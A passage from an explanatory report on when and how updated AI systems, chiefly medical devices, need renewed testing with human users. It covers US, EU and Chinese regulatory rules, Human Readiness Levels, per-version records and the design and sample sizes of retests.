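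One way to choose a less arbitrary threshold is to base it on the harm a mistake would do. As in the sorting game, the more harm each mistake does, the fewer new errors it takes to cancel out a system's benefit. A 5% limit on new errors might therefore be tolerable in a warehouse but reckless in an intensive care unit. Afdideh and colleagues likewise say that manufacturers should derive their limits from a formal hazard analysis or from published clinical benchmarks.

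Publishing a threshold creates another problem. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may tune their systems to the questions used for measurement while behaviour elsewhere drifts. Changing the questions regularly, or keeping some secret, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

So far, no one appears to have shown that crossing a threshold reliably predicts worse decisions or poorly calibrated reliance. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and they used past records and simulations in which no clinician used the programs. Abraham and Bucknall also describe theirs as examples. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* recommends testing such limits against patients' comprehension, complaints and differences between groups, which is the right kind of study but is still only a plan.

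A direct test would have experienced users work with several updates at different distances from an assessed version, and find the distance at which their joint performance with the system begins to decline. That distance would probably differ between jobs, and between users who know the old version well and new users. Until someone runs such studies, an organisation that sets ε = 0.10 can apply the rule consistently but has no evidence that 0.10 is the right number.

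## What do regulators require when an AI system changes?

An organisation can set its own triggers for review, but for some systems the law also requires certain changes to be reviewed. The rules for medical devices are the most detailed. US manufacturers can agree future changes with the regulator in advance, while in the EU, review depends on whether a change affects compliance with the law's requirements. China does not allow devices to learn while in use and divides updates into major and minor ones. These rules mostly concern the safety and performance of the product, so a change can satisfy them without anyone testing it with users.

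### Agreeing changes in advance in the United States

A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This creates a lot of paperwork for products that change often. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route, and manufacturers had submitted 53,315 supplementary applications for them, or about 32 per device (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*). Approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year.

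A predetermined change control plan avoids repeated applications. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts set out in the FDA's December 2024 edition:

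- a description of the planned modifications and the reason for each
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

The company's plan for the stroke program in the earlier example might include retraining once a year on new scans. Under the 2024 text, the description should also state whether software will make the change automatically, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Retraining, support for new scanners and improvements for a particular group of patients may all qualify, but the intended use has to stay the same.

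A plan may cover a device that learns continuously, or copies of a device that adapt to different hospitals. The FDA suggests setting clear limits on automatic updates and discussing them with the agency first.

The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. The test data must be separate from the training data and should represent the intended patients, including in age and disease severity. The company sets its acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. These comparisons help to catch small changes that add up, but a human-factors assessor needs a comparison with the last assessed version, which may be neither of these.

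If a new version fails the criteria, the company has to record the failure and may not release the change. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

Carvalho and colleagues explain that the impact assessment should cover the risks of harm and bias from each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The cumulative effect matters to users too, because doctors have to adapt to both a retrained model and a new way of calculating its scores, even though each change may seem minor.

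The guidance consists of recommendations, but the FDA says that deviating from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can then seize it or seek an injunction. Changes outside the plan still require a new application, according to a summary of the current guidance by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

At the end of 2024, Carvalho and colleagues found that only 15 of 1,016 authorised AI devices (about 1.5%) had such a plan.

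Because a plan sets its criteria in advance, it makes an awkward test result harder to dismiss as minor, but it can miss problems the criteria don't cover. The FDA does not intend to review again the changes a company makes under its plan, even when the company later applies for something else. The agency's first review of the plan is therefore the best chance to notice if the criteria leave out, for example, older patients.

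### When does the FDA expect new tests with users?

The agency's guidance on what human-factors information to submit took effect in August 2026. Fiala and Maiorana explain that manufacturers use a flowchart to place each application in one of three categories. For a modified device, manufacturers first check whether the change affects the user interface, intended users, intended uses, environment, training or labelling, including the instructions. If it affects none of these, the application falls into Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary.

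If the change does affect one of them, the company considers whether it adds a critical task or affects an existing one. If not, the application is in Category 2, and the company explains why it is not submitting a new user test. If a critical task is involved, the company considers how complex the interface is, whether users have a history of errors with it, and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. It then either submits a new test, which is Category 3, or explains why none is needed.

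| Change in the FDA's examples | Category | What the company submits |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm for detecting lesions in the digestive tract | 1 | Conclusion and short summary |
| Larger drug reservoir in an implanted pump | 2 | Reasons for not submitting a new user test |
| Touchscreen with new icons for programming the pump | 3 | Full report, including a new user test |

The pump's larger reservoir calls for more human-factors documentation than the new algorithm because the company has to change the label, even though doctors program the pump exactly as before. A new detection algorithm could alter a doctor's work far more by changing which lesions she has to look for herself. The FDA's example treats the algorithm change as leaving the interface unaffected, although the output is arguably part of the interface, since it is what the doctor sees.

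The categories determine only what a company sends to the FDA. At the agency's public briefing, Fiala confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same validation testing standard as a similar device in Category 3. Manufacturers should follow their own procedures to decide when to test with users, and the FDA recommends that they keep the results whether or not they submit them. A company that submits no test data may therefore still have run tests, but FDA reviewers may never see whether doctors could work with the new version.

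The 2016 edition of the FDA's main human-factors guidance recommends a risk analysis that covers every user interaction a modification affects, directly or indirectly. The company uses this analysis to decide whether it needs another user test, which it can limit to the affected interactions. According to Emergo by UL, the August 2026 revision keeps the core expectations for testing unchanged. Under this approach, there is a good case for a new test when a program starts giving different advice about older patients, because doctors may need to check that advice more closely.

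A change control plan does not remove this duty. The FDA says one purpose of the protocol is to ensure that the company still produces the information it would have had to submit without a plan. So if an ordinary application for the same change would have needed a user test, the company has to run the test and keep the results. The protocol should also confirm that the company will validate the new version the same way as the previous one, or identify any differences. A company that tested the first version with 30 people should not be able to drop that test from its plan without mentioning it.

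### The EU's test of "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act applies across many sectors, with its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data, instructions and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", as defined in Article 3(23).

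Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, such as when a program that used to advise doctors starts making the decision itself. A change is also substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems.

For systems that continue to learn, the Act does not count a change as substantial if the provider defined it in advance, assessed it in the original conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles the US change control plan, but Carvalho and colleagues criticise the Act for giving far less guidance on how to plan such changes and on what "substantial" means.

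The definition does not specify how much a change must affect compliance to count as substantial. Suppose retraining lowers a program's accuracy for older patients from 90% to 86%. On a strict reading, any measurable loss of accuracy affects compliance, while on a looser reading the loss matters only if the program no longer meets the accuracy requirement. Article 96 calls for the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, September 2026) still described the supporting guidance as evolving.

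For human-factors assessors, the Act has an advantage over the FDA's flowchart because human oversight is one of its requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley list new explanations, a new procedure for stopping the system and revised oversight roles among the changes that can affect compliance. Changes to the interface and the instructions can also affect it. If such a change affects compliance and the provider did not plan it, the system needs a new conformity assessment even if the model is unchanged.

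The oversight requirement could also apply to a retrained model. Khan and Saeed summarise it as requiring that clinicians be able to understand, question and override the system's advice. An assessor could argue that an update affects compliance if doctors can no longer tell which advice to question, as happened to the radiologist. But the Act does not prescribe a user test to settle this. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted updates change how people should rely on a system without requiring a new assessment.

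These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as deciding who gets a loan, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In the meantime, medical software has to comply with the EU's medical-device rules.

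The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for such products if the existing safety laws protect people equally well. Khan and Saeed account for the amendment and still treat substantial modification as a legal threshold. For example, a company that substantially modifies a medical system built on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider.

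The company selling the medical product may not control the underlying model, and Khan and Saeed warn that the model's developer could retrain it. The seller would be responsible for compliance but might have no contractual right to the documentation it needs. Khan and Saeed recommend making that documentation a condition of the purchase. The companies and the hospital still have to settle who must monitor such changes and who must act on them.

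### Major and minor changes in China

China's medical-device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow a device to keep learning while in use. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, explain that the algorithm has to stay fixed, so that it gives the same result for the same input. Manufacturers can still release updates, which fall into two groups:

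- If the manufacturer changes the algorithm itself, the regulator normally treats the change as major and has to review it.
- If the manufacturer only adds training data, the change is major if performance differs significantly, in the statistical sense, from the last registered version. Otherwise it is minor, and the manufacturer handles it through its own quality system.

A fixed model is easier to test with people. Comparing each update with the last registered version stops small changes from adding up unnoticed.

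But equally accurate versions of a model can give different answers, as Yan and colleagues' image classifiers did, so a retrained model could often disagree with its predecessor and still count as a minor change. A new algorithm would normally count as a major change even if users noticed nothing. A significant improvement also counts as a difference, so it can require a review on its own.

According to Liu and Yu, China's regulator requires manufacturers to analyse how performance varies with factors such as patients' age, the type of scanner and the form of the disease. Manufacturers can use the results to add warnings or restrictions to the instructions. Liu and Yu do not say whether a significant difference in one of these groups is enough to make an update major.

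### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose the company retrains its stroke program without changing the algorithm, the interface or the intended purpose. As in the earlier invented example, overall accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, but accuracy for patients over 75 falls from 90% to 86%. The program also recommends transfer for older patients more often than before. The EU row of the table lists the requirements that will apply from August 2028.

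| Rules | The update can pass if | The rules stop it or require a review if | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, with a plan | The plan covers retraining and the new version meets all the criteria | It fails a criterion or falls outside the plan | Required if the protocol includes them |
| US, without a plan | It could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | It could | No new data in the application if it is in Category 1 |
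| EU AI Act | The provider planned and assessed it in advance, or it does not affect compliance | The provider did not plan it and it affects compliance | No particular test prescribed |
| China | Performance does not differ significantly | Performance differs significantly | The major/minor rule depends on performance, not on users' responses |

Under a US plan, whether the company can release the update depends on the criteria it committed to. If the only criterion is an overall accuracy of at least 92%, the update passes. If the plan also requires at least 88% for patients over 75, the company is not allowed to release it. The FDA's emphasis on representative data gives reviewers a reason to ask for a criterion for specific patient groups.

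Without a plan, the company would probably have to apply again, because more wrong advice about older stroke patients could significantly affect safety. The FDA could then examine the program's results for that group. But if the interface, training and labelling stay the same, the application would fall into Category 1 and would include no new evidence about how doctors respond.

But if the company adds a warning to the instructions that the program is less accurate for patients over 75, it has changed the labelling and has to consider critical tasks. Deciding where to send a stroke patient is very likely one, since a mistake could cause serious harm. The company would then have to submit a user test or explain why it is not needed. A company that warns doctors may therefore have more human-factors work to do than one that leaves the instructions alone. That is a poor incentive, although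 the FDA works against it by recommending that companies update the labelling when a planned change affects use.

In the EU, the outcome would depend mostly on the original documentation. If the provider had planned yearly retraining and had assessed accuracy of 85% to 95% for older patients, the update could go ahead without a new conformity assessment. If it had not planned the change, the loss of accuracy for older patients could make the modification substantial. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. If they gave a figure of 90% for patients over 75, that figure would no longer be true.

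In China, whether the update counts as major could depend on how many patients the company tests. If it tests the old and new versions on separate groups of 1,000 patients, a rise from 92% to 93% could easily be due to chance, so the update would count as minor. With 6,000 patients in each group, the same rise would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the update would be major. The loss for older patients is larger and would be significant with just over 500 of them in each group, but only if the company analysed them separately. A manufacturer that tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to submit its update for review.

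None of these rules automatically requires a user test when the program's advice about older patients changes. However, a company with a US plan can commit itself to one. For instance, its protocol could require a test with emergency doctors whenever the share of patients recommended for transfer changes by more than five percentage points in any age group. Once the FDA had authorised that plan, releasing such an update without the test would deviate from it.

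## What should be recorded for each version, and which checkpoints reopened?

If a protocol requires a new test when the share of transfers changes by five percentage points, the organisation must know the old share and which version produced it. It therefore needs a version record that ties the evidence from people to the exact version they used. It also has to decide how much of the original assessment to repeat. Yalim and Handley address both problems by adapting the Human Readiness Levels (HRLs), a nine-level scale of how ready a system is for its users.

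### The nine levels

Engineers have long rated new technology on NASA's nine Technology Readiness Levels, which run from basic principles to a system proven in operation. A technology can score well on that scale and still be too hard to use. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* (Salazar, See and colleagues) traces the scale's human counterpart to a 2010 proposal. A working group of nearly 30 people from US agencies, industry and universities later developed the human scale further, and it became the standard ANSI/HFES-400 in 2021.

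| Phase | Level | What the team has done |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research and development | 1 | Observed and reported the relevant human characteristics, performance and behaviour |
| | 2 | Defined human-centred concepts, applications and guidelines |
| | 3 | Set requirements for supporting people's performance and their interaction with the technology |
| Technology demonstrations | 4 | Completed modelling, tests of parts of the task and comparisons of design options |
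| | 5 | Evaluated prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the task |
| | 6 | Demonstrated the mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or the actual environment |
| Full-scale testing, production and deployment | 7 | Tested the design in the operational environment with representative users |
| | 8 | Tested and approved the completed system in actual operations with representative users |
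| | 9 | Used the system successfully across its full range of operations, with systematic monitoring of how people and system perform |

The working group's version had 74 yes/no questions spread over the nine levels. One question at level 1 is whether the team has identified potential key user characteristics. Each level also has exit criteria and a list of the evidence a team needs before it can move up. The aim is to give managers a single number, so they can see when a technically mature product is not ready for its users.

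The scale suits equipment that rarely changes once it is in service. Level 8 applies to completed hardware and software, but a model that developers retrain every month is never complete in that sense. Level 9 includes monitoring, but its definition doesn't cover what to do when the system itself changes.

### A technical and a social criterion at every level

Yalim and Handley require an AI system to meet two exit criteria at each level, a technical one that mostly concerns the data and the model, and a social one that concerns the people. Their example is a model that scores repair jobs in industrial maintenance. Engineers, technical staff and managers have to rank these jobs using a large stock of failure records, which they interpret differently depending on their knowledge and experience. The model should make the ranking more consistent and reduce the work.

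At level 4, the developers train and tune the model until it meets performance targets they set beforehand. Maintenance staff try an early prototype in simulated scenarios, using its scores to help rank jobs.

By level 7, both criteria call for tests in live operation. The developers run the model on real records and work orders and measure its accuracy, false alarms and misses. Staff use the final system for everything from standard maintenance to emergencies.

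Retraining first comes up at level 8, where the technical criterion covers ongoing monitoring and periodic updates, possibly with automatic alerts when performance drops. The social criterion calls for extensive tests with staff in actual operations but does not tie those tests to the updates. A team could test the system with staff once, retrain the model every month and still meet both criteria as written.

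At level 9, periodic evaluations by human-factors experts fall under the technical criterion, and the social criterion covers privacy, fairness and transparency. This division is easy to misread, and a team that checked only the social criterion would not look at reliance.

### Proposals for retrained systems

Yalim and Handley propose human-factors documentation for each version of a system that changes. They base it on model cards, short documents that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to report a model's intended uses and performance. Model cards do not show how people use, trust or act on a system in complicated settings. The team would use the new documentation to track usability, explainability and trust, and would reconfirm all three for each version.

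They also want teams to return to the HRL checkpoints with every significant update and recheck three things. For the maintenance tool, these could mean the following:

- **Trust calibration:** whether staff rely on the ranking for the kinds of job it gets right and question it elsewhere
- **Interpretability:** whether staff can tell why a job is near the top of the list
- **Task allocation:** whether the right decisions still fall to the tool and to each group of staff

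Reconfirming usability and trust in the documentation for every version would mean testing people after even the smallest release, whereas the checkpoints reopen only after a significant update. Updating the record for every version but testing people only when a reassessment trigger is met would reduce the amount of testing.

### Three updates to the maintenance tool

Yalim and Handley do not specify which levels to reopen. Other readiness schemes at least allow a project to return to earlier levels. *RAIL* (2026), which combines several readiness scales for AI, describes a scheme by Lavin and colleagues that includes formal reviews between levels and "switchbacks" to earlier ones.

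Where to restart depends on what went wrong. *A Goal, Question, Metric Approach to Coherent Use Integration* (Rassmann, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI tool for diagnosing a zombie virus. Its score on a combined measure of misses and false alarms falls from 0.95 to 0.75 because the virus evolves. Doctors also misuse or ignore the tool five times for every time they use it correctly. New training data might restore the score, but the developers would have to return to the design to change how doctors use the tool.

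The table applies this reasoning to three invented updates to the maintenance tool. It is an illustration based on the level descriptions, and neither Yalim and Handley nor the standard prescribes it. Monitoring at level 9 continues throughout.

| Update | Technical levels to recheck | Social levels to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for marking a job as urgent | 4 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Vibration readings added as a data source | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8, with 1 and 2 limited to the new data |
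| Tool issues work orders instead of advising | 4 to 8 | 1 to 8 |

Suppose 200 jobs come in each week and 24 of them are urgent. The tool used to mark 20 jobs, of which 16 were urgent. With the lower threshold it marks 30, of which 21 are urgent. It now misses three urgent jobs instead of eight, but it raises nine false alarms instead of four. The users and the data are the same, so the evidence from levels 1 and 2 still holds. If the team set a limit of 25 urgent notices a week at level 3, it has to revise either the limit or the update. Developers can quickly recalculate the error rates on stored cases. To learn whether staff can deal with 30 notices and still take them seriously, the team needs a trial in live work, where people have other things to do.

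The vibration readings require more work. At level 1, the team has to identify the new inputs and study how well staff can interpret them, as it did for the maintenance records. A technician could previously check a surprising ranking by reading the failure record, but that no longer works if a job is at the top of the list because of a reading she never sees. The team has to decide at level 3 what the screen should show, and then test it with her and her colleagues.

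Perhaps only the newer machines have vibration sensors. Yalim and Handley warn of "ethical debt", meaning biases that emerge gradually after deployment, such as a model coming to give older equipment too little priority. The tests should therefore include jobs on machines without sensors, and later monitoring should compare these with jobs on machines that have them.

The third update does not change the model, so its compatibility score is 1. Suppose the tool ranks five of every 100 urgent jobs too low, and staff who review the list catch four of them. If the tool issues the work orders itself without review, all five could go wrong instead of one. The developers can keep their evidence about the data and the choice of model, but they need a stricter performance target at level 4, and at level 6 they have to check that the tool writes correct orders into the maintenance system. Almost all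 of the evidence from people no longer applies, because staff used to rank jobs with advice and now supervise a system in which they seldom have to intervene, which is a different task with different weaknesses.

A team could apply the same reasoning to a real update by going through the scale's questions from level 1 upwards and marking every "yes" that the change might turn into a "no". The 74 questions would take less than four hours at three minutes each. Starting at level 1 saves money, because a requirement that fails at level 3 can stop an update before anyone organises a live trial.

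A manager would learn more from a list of the reopened questions than from a single number. *RAIL* mentions a rule that a product's overall readiness is the lowest level among its dimensions. If a team treated each reopened level as not yet met, the new threshold would take a tool in daily use from level 9 down to level 2, and either of the other updates would take it below the lowest level.

### What to put in a version record

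A useful record lets someone who was not involved in the test tell what it covered and whether the result still applies. The entries below are invented and describe version 3.2 of the maintenance tool, after the threshold change.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | 3.2, in service since 4 May 2026 |
| Model and data | Identifier of the model file; failure records from 2019 to 2025 |
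| Settings and prompt | Jobs scoring above 0.60 marked as urgent; no prompt, because this is not a language model |
| Interface and instructions | Screen design 2.1; user guide of April 2026; two-hour training course |
| Last assessed version | 3.0 |
| Users and tasks tested | 15 engineers, 15 technicians and 15 managers; 40 jobs each, including six emergencies |
| Results | Users accepted 93% of the right rankings and overruled 71% of the wrong ones |
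| Known new errors since 3.0 | 12 of 800 previously right rankings, nine of them for pumps installed before 2005 |
| Evidence lapses if | The compatibility score falls below 0.95 overall or 0.90 for any type of equipment; urgent notices exceed 35 a week; a third of the staff are new; or 12 months pass |
| Person responsible | Head of maintenance planning |

Naming the last assessed version keeps readers from mistaking old evidence for new. If a team copied the 93% and 71% into each new record without saying they came from version 3.0, someone reading the record for version 3.9 might think that staff had tested that version.

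Evidence can also lapse for only some cases. The compatibility score between versions 3.0 and 3.2 is 788/800, or 0.985, which is well above the limit. But if version 3.0 was right about 60 of the old pumps, the score for those pumps is 51/60, or 0.85. Under the conditions in the record, the evidence no longer holds for old pumps, so the team can limit the new test to them.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, provide a broader checklist for reporting AI evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers. It mostly concerns tests of models, but several items are also useful for tests with people. Evaluators should record the settings they actually used as well as those they planned, along with any departures from the plan. They should describe how the system they tested differs from the one in service. For later use, the checklist covers

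- how the evaluators number versions and log changes,
- what would make the evaluation valid for a new model, and what would require a redesign,
- which events, such as a shift in performance or a change to the system, call for a re-evaluation, and
- what happens once one of those events occurs.

The last item matters because a condition such as "12 months pass" has no effect unless someone is assigned to check the date and has the authority to act.

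Published reports leave most of this out. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each report gave the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and measure. Temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary, was missing for 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and test, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. Evaluators may have kept better notes than they published, but a hospital or factory relying on the published results can't see those notes.

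The field for stating whether a model or test was still maintained, out of date or superseded was empty in every case. An organisation would need this information to know that its evidence might have lapsed. The field is voluntary and must be filled in by hand, and Reuel and colleagues also note that developers have not widely adopted forms that require manual entry.

A version record should therefore require as little typing as possible. Release software can record the model file, the data and the settings automatically. Assessors still have to write down whom they tested, what they found and when the evidence lapses. An organisation could set the software to block any release that lacks those entries. Little guidance covers what to do after release. Of the 730 recommendations that Reuel and colleagues extracted from the 52 papers, only 5% concerned monitoring after deployment and 9% concerned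 evaluation by people.

### What counts as a version?

The safest rule is to record a new version whenever anything in the record's first four rows changes, even if the only change is a rewritten user guide and the software is identical. Whether the new version needs a test with people is a separate decision. Separating the two decisions makes the records more reliable, because a team that wants to avoid a test gains nothing by leaving a change out of the log.

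For a model that learns online, dated snapshots serve as the versions. Each snapshot should include the model's weights and everything else that affects the output, such as thresholds and stored feedback. The system should log which snapshot was current when it produced each output. During a test with people, developers can pause the learning so that every participant uses the same snapshot. If pausing isn't possible, they should record which snapshot each participant used.

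How often to save a snapshot depends on how fast the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the assessment evidence is no longer valid once the system differs from the last assessed version by more than 0.10, on whatever measure the organisation uses, and that difference can grow by 0.02 a day. It could grow by 0.14 between weekly snapshots, so the system might pass the limit days before anyone could tell. With daily snapshots, the system could be at most 0.02 past the limit at the first check after passing it. Copies that learn at different sites need separate series of snapshots.

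Reuel and colleagues found one hosted language model listed in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". They link such variants to a single identifier so that they can combine results from many sources. A version record should instead keep the exact name, because only "gpt-4-0613" includes a date.

The organisation should also save the full text of its prompt, the settings, the documents and tools the model can use, and the date of every test. It often can't find out what instructions and filters the provider uses. It should then record these as "not disclosed", so that later readers know they may have changed.

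Because of such gaps, the organisation also needs evidence that the model still behaves as it did during the assessment. It can ask the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with those from the assessment. It should ask each question many times, as Xu and Wu did. If the answers shift beyond their normal variation, the organisation should record a new version starting on that date, even if the provider has announced no change. In practice, a version of a hosted model is therefore a recorded configuration together with the period in which its behaviour stayed stable.

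### Objections and recent uses

Yalim and Handley accept several objections to their framework, including that there are no standard measures for social criteria such as "appropriate interpretability" or "trust calibration", so two teams could assess the same tool and disagree about whether it passes. As a partial remedy, *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes measuring the readiness of people and AI together from records of their interaction instead of from reported trust. These records would cover outcomes, reliance, signs of danger and learning over time.

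The framework also requires considerable resources, including experts in both AI engineering and human factors, repeated tests with users, and long-term funding for monitoring at levels 8 and 9. Yalim and Handley concede that this may be impractical for small organisations and for teams that release software in quick cycles, which often update the most. Salazar and colleagues similarly report that staff at Sandia National Laboratories liked the original scale but wanted it built into existing procedures so that it wouldn't burden engineers who were already overloaded.

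A system's behaviour can still drift unnoticed between reviews, although a date in the lapse conditions limits how long this can continue. Predefined criteria may miss unanticipated developments, such as new kinds of misuse. Yalim and Handley think the framework may need fundamental rethinking for large language models, whose outputs are hard to predict and whose developers keep much about them secret.

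The framework's most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that it works. The maintenance case describes what a team should do at each level but reports no results from doing it. Yalim and Handley call for data on whether the levels reduce human error, save money or keep trust calibrated over time. The evidence for the original scale is also thin. About 15 members of the working group tried it on past projects with known problems, looking for the first question that would have revealed each one. They had helped develop the scale and knew there was a problem to find, which made the task much easier than assessing a new system.

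The US Department of Defense has nevertheless made the scale an official standard (USD(R&E), *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) includes a Human Readiness Level as one criterion in a proposed framework for military AI. It calls for evidence that operators have had training and that their trust is calibrated, but notes that the assessment can be subjective.

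The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which publishes the scale, is planning a separate standard for testing people and AI systems together. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) describes a series of tests across the Human Readiness Levels that begins early in development and continues as the AI system changes. Assessors would examine whether people can detect when the AI is inaccurate and handle the situation, an ability the imaginary radiologist lost after her program's update. The plan leaves out privacy, which Yalim and Handley include at level 9, and tests of the AI alone. The document will be guidance, and the published outline does not specify which levels an update should reopen.

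## How can a changed system be tested again with people?

Once a reassessment is triggered, the new test usually has to be done with less time and money than the first. Welzel, Cotte and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Human-Serving Digitization of Health Care Needs Integrated Automated System-Level Assessment Tools*, write that developers of medical software typically run automated tests before a release but rarely repeat a comprehensive human-factors assessment after a minor change, even though minor changes add up to major ones. They give no data for this, but the cost of a full test makes it plausible.

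The National Academies committee calls for tests with users before each software update, particularly if the update changes what the system displays or how it behaves. Testers would check, among other things, how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour. The committee also wants tests with people after "meaningful" changes to systems already in service, but concedes that someone still has to define "meaningful".

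### Which evidence can be reused?

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* examines "projectibility", or whether a result observed in some cases justifies a claim about others. It describes each result by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. A result can carry over to a new situation only if all five match or separate evidence accounts for any difference, and only if the assumptions behind the result still hold. The new conclusion inherits any uncertainty in the old one. An update changes the object tested, so claims about a system's outputs need new evidence whenever the version changes materially. A team can often reuse its rules for choosing cases, its reference answers and its evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, just as the hospital kept its definition of a good letter and its scoring procedure.

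Human review should not automatically be counted as one of those unchanged parts, because the same procedure can remove a larger share of defects from one kind of output than from another. In the paper's invented example, a law firm uses a program to draft memos on employment law, and lawyers check every memo. On questions about termination clauses, review reduced the number of memos with a serious defect from 38 of 200 to one, a 97% reduction. On questions about notice periods, it reduced the number from 52 to 18, or by 65%.

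Suppose a new model halves the defective drafts on termination clauses to 19 in 200. If the firm assumes its lawyers will still catch 97% of them, it will expect about one defective memo in 400. But if the remaining errors are harder to spot and the lawyers catch only 65%, nearly seven memos in 200 will be defective, which exceeds the firm's 3% limit. This is plausible because, according to the paper, stronger systems may make more fluent errors that reviewers are more likely to trust. The firm can keep its scoring rules, its limit and, if the law hasn't changed, its list of the authorities each memo should cite, but it needs lawyers to review drafts from the new model.

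How much of an earlier assessment a team can reuse also depends on which results it kept. The paper cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in the score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved by a median of 6.8 points. A team that kept only the average from its first assessment can't tell which cases people now handle differently, so the version record should link to the result for each case.

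### Who should take part, and on which cases?

A retest has to separate the effect of the new version from the effect of having learned the old one. Three groups make this possible:

- experienced users who keep working with the old version
- experienced users who switch to the new version
- newcomers who learn only the new version

Suppose the first group makes the right decision in 80% of cases and the second in 75%. If newcomers reach 80%, the new version is usable and old habits are the likely problem, so clearer notice of the change or a short course may solve it. If newcomers reach only 75%, the new version itself is probably harder to work with. The newcomers should know the job but not the program, like nurses from a ward that doesn't use it, because otherwise a lack of expertise could look like an effect of the update.

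Assessors should measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately, because users' overall accuracy can stay the same when their reliance changes. Suppose an old program gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases, and users accept 90% of its right answers and overrule 40% of its wrong ones. They make the right decision 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). The new version is right in 85% of cases, and users still accept 90% of its right answers but overrule only 23% of its wrong ones. They still make the right decision about 80% of the time, although they have become much worse at catching errors.

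The cases on which the two versions disagree are the most informative. If they disagree on 20% of cases, a random set of 20 will contain only about four such cases. An assessor can instead give each participant ten cases on which the versions disagree and ten on which they agree, then weight the results by how common each kind is in real work. If experienced users of the new version get 55% of the disagreement cases and 80% of the agreement cases right, the plain average is 67.5%, which exaggerates the harm. The weighted result is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 80% = 75%. This method makes the estimate for the disagreement cases more precise but the overall estimate slightly less precise.

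Reweighting corrects the arithmetic, but it does not undo the effect of the altered mix of cases on people's behaviour. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes that how well people detect errors depends partly on how common the errors are, as well as on workload and incentives. A session full of surprising answers may make participants more alert than they would be at work, so it is safer to start with a realistic mix and present the extra cases later.

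Assessors can measure relearning by dividing the test into blocks and counting how many cases experienced users need before they do as well as they did with the old version. Participants should get only the feedback that real work provides, because extra feedback will probably make relearning look faster than it is.

A single session may also be too short to show how trust changes. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers took five drives in a partly automated car. Their trust was higher just before the fourth and fifth drives than just before the first, and it dipped after the fifth drive, when the automation failed. A test with only one drive would have missed both changes.

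### How many people does a retest need?

Suppose the assessor wants to detect a fall in correct decisions from 80% to 75%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If every decision were independent, the number needed for each version would be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

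Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 when they are identical. If each person makes *m* decisions, the assessor has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If each person makes 20 decisions and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 3,200 decisions per version, from 160 people.

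Most organisations cannot run a full retest at every release. With monthly releases, comparing the two groups of experienced users would take 3,840 participants a year, not counting newcomers. Few organisations can spare that many users, and each user can encounter a new version for the first time only once.

The table shows what other designs would need to detect the same fall.

| Design | People needed |
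|---|---|
| Separate groups, 20 typical cases each | About 160 per version |
| Separate groups, 100 typical cases each | About 120 per version |
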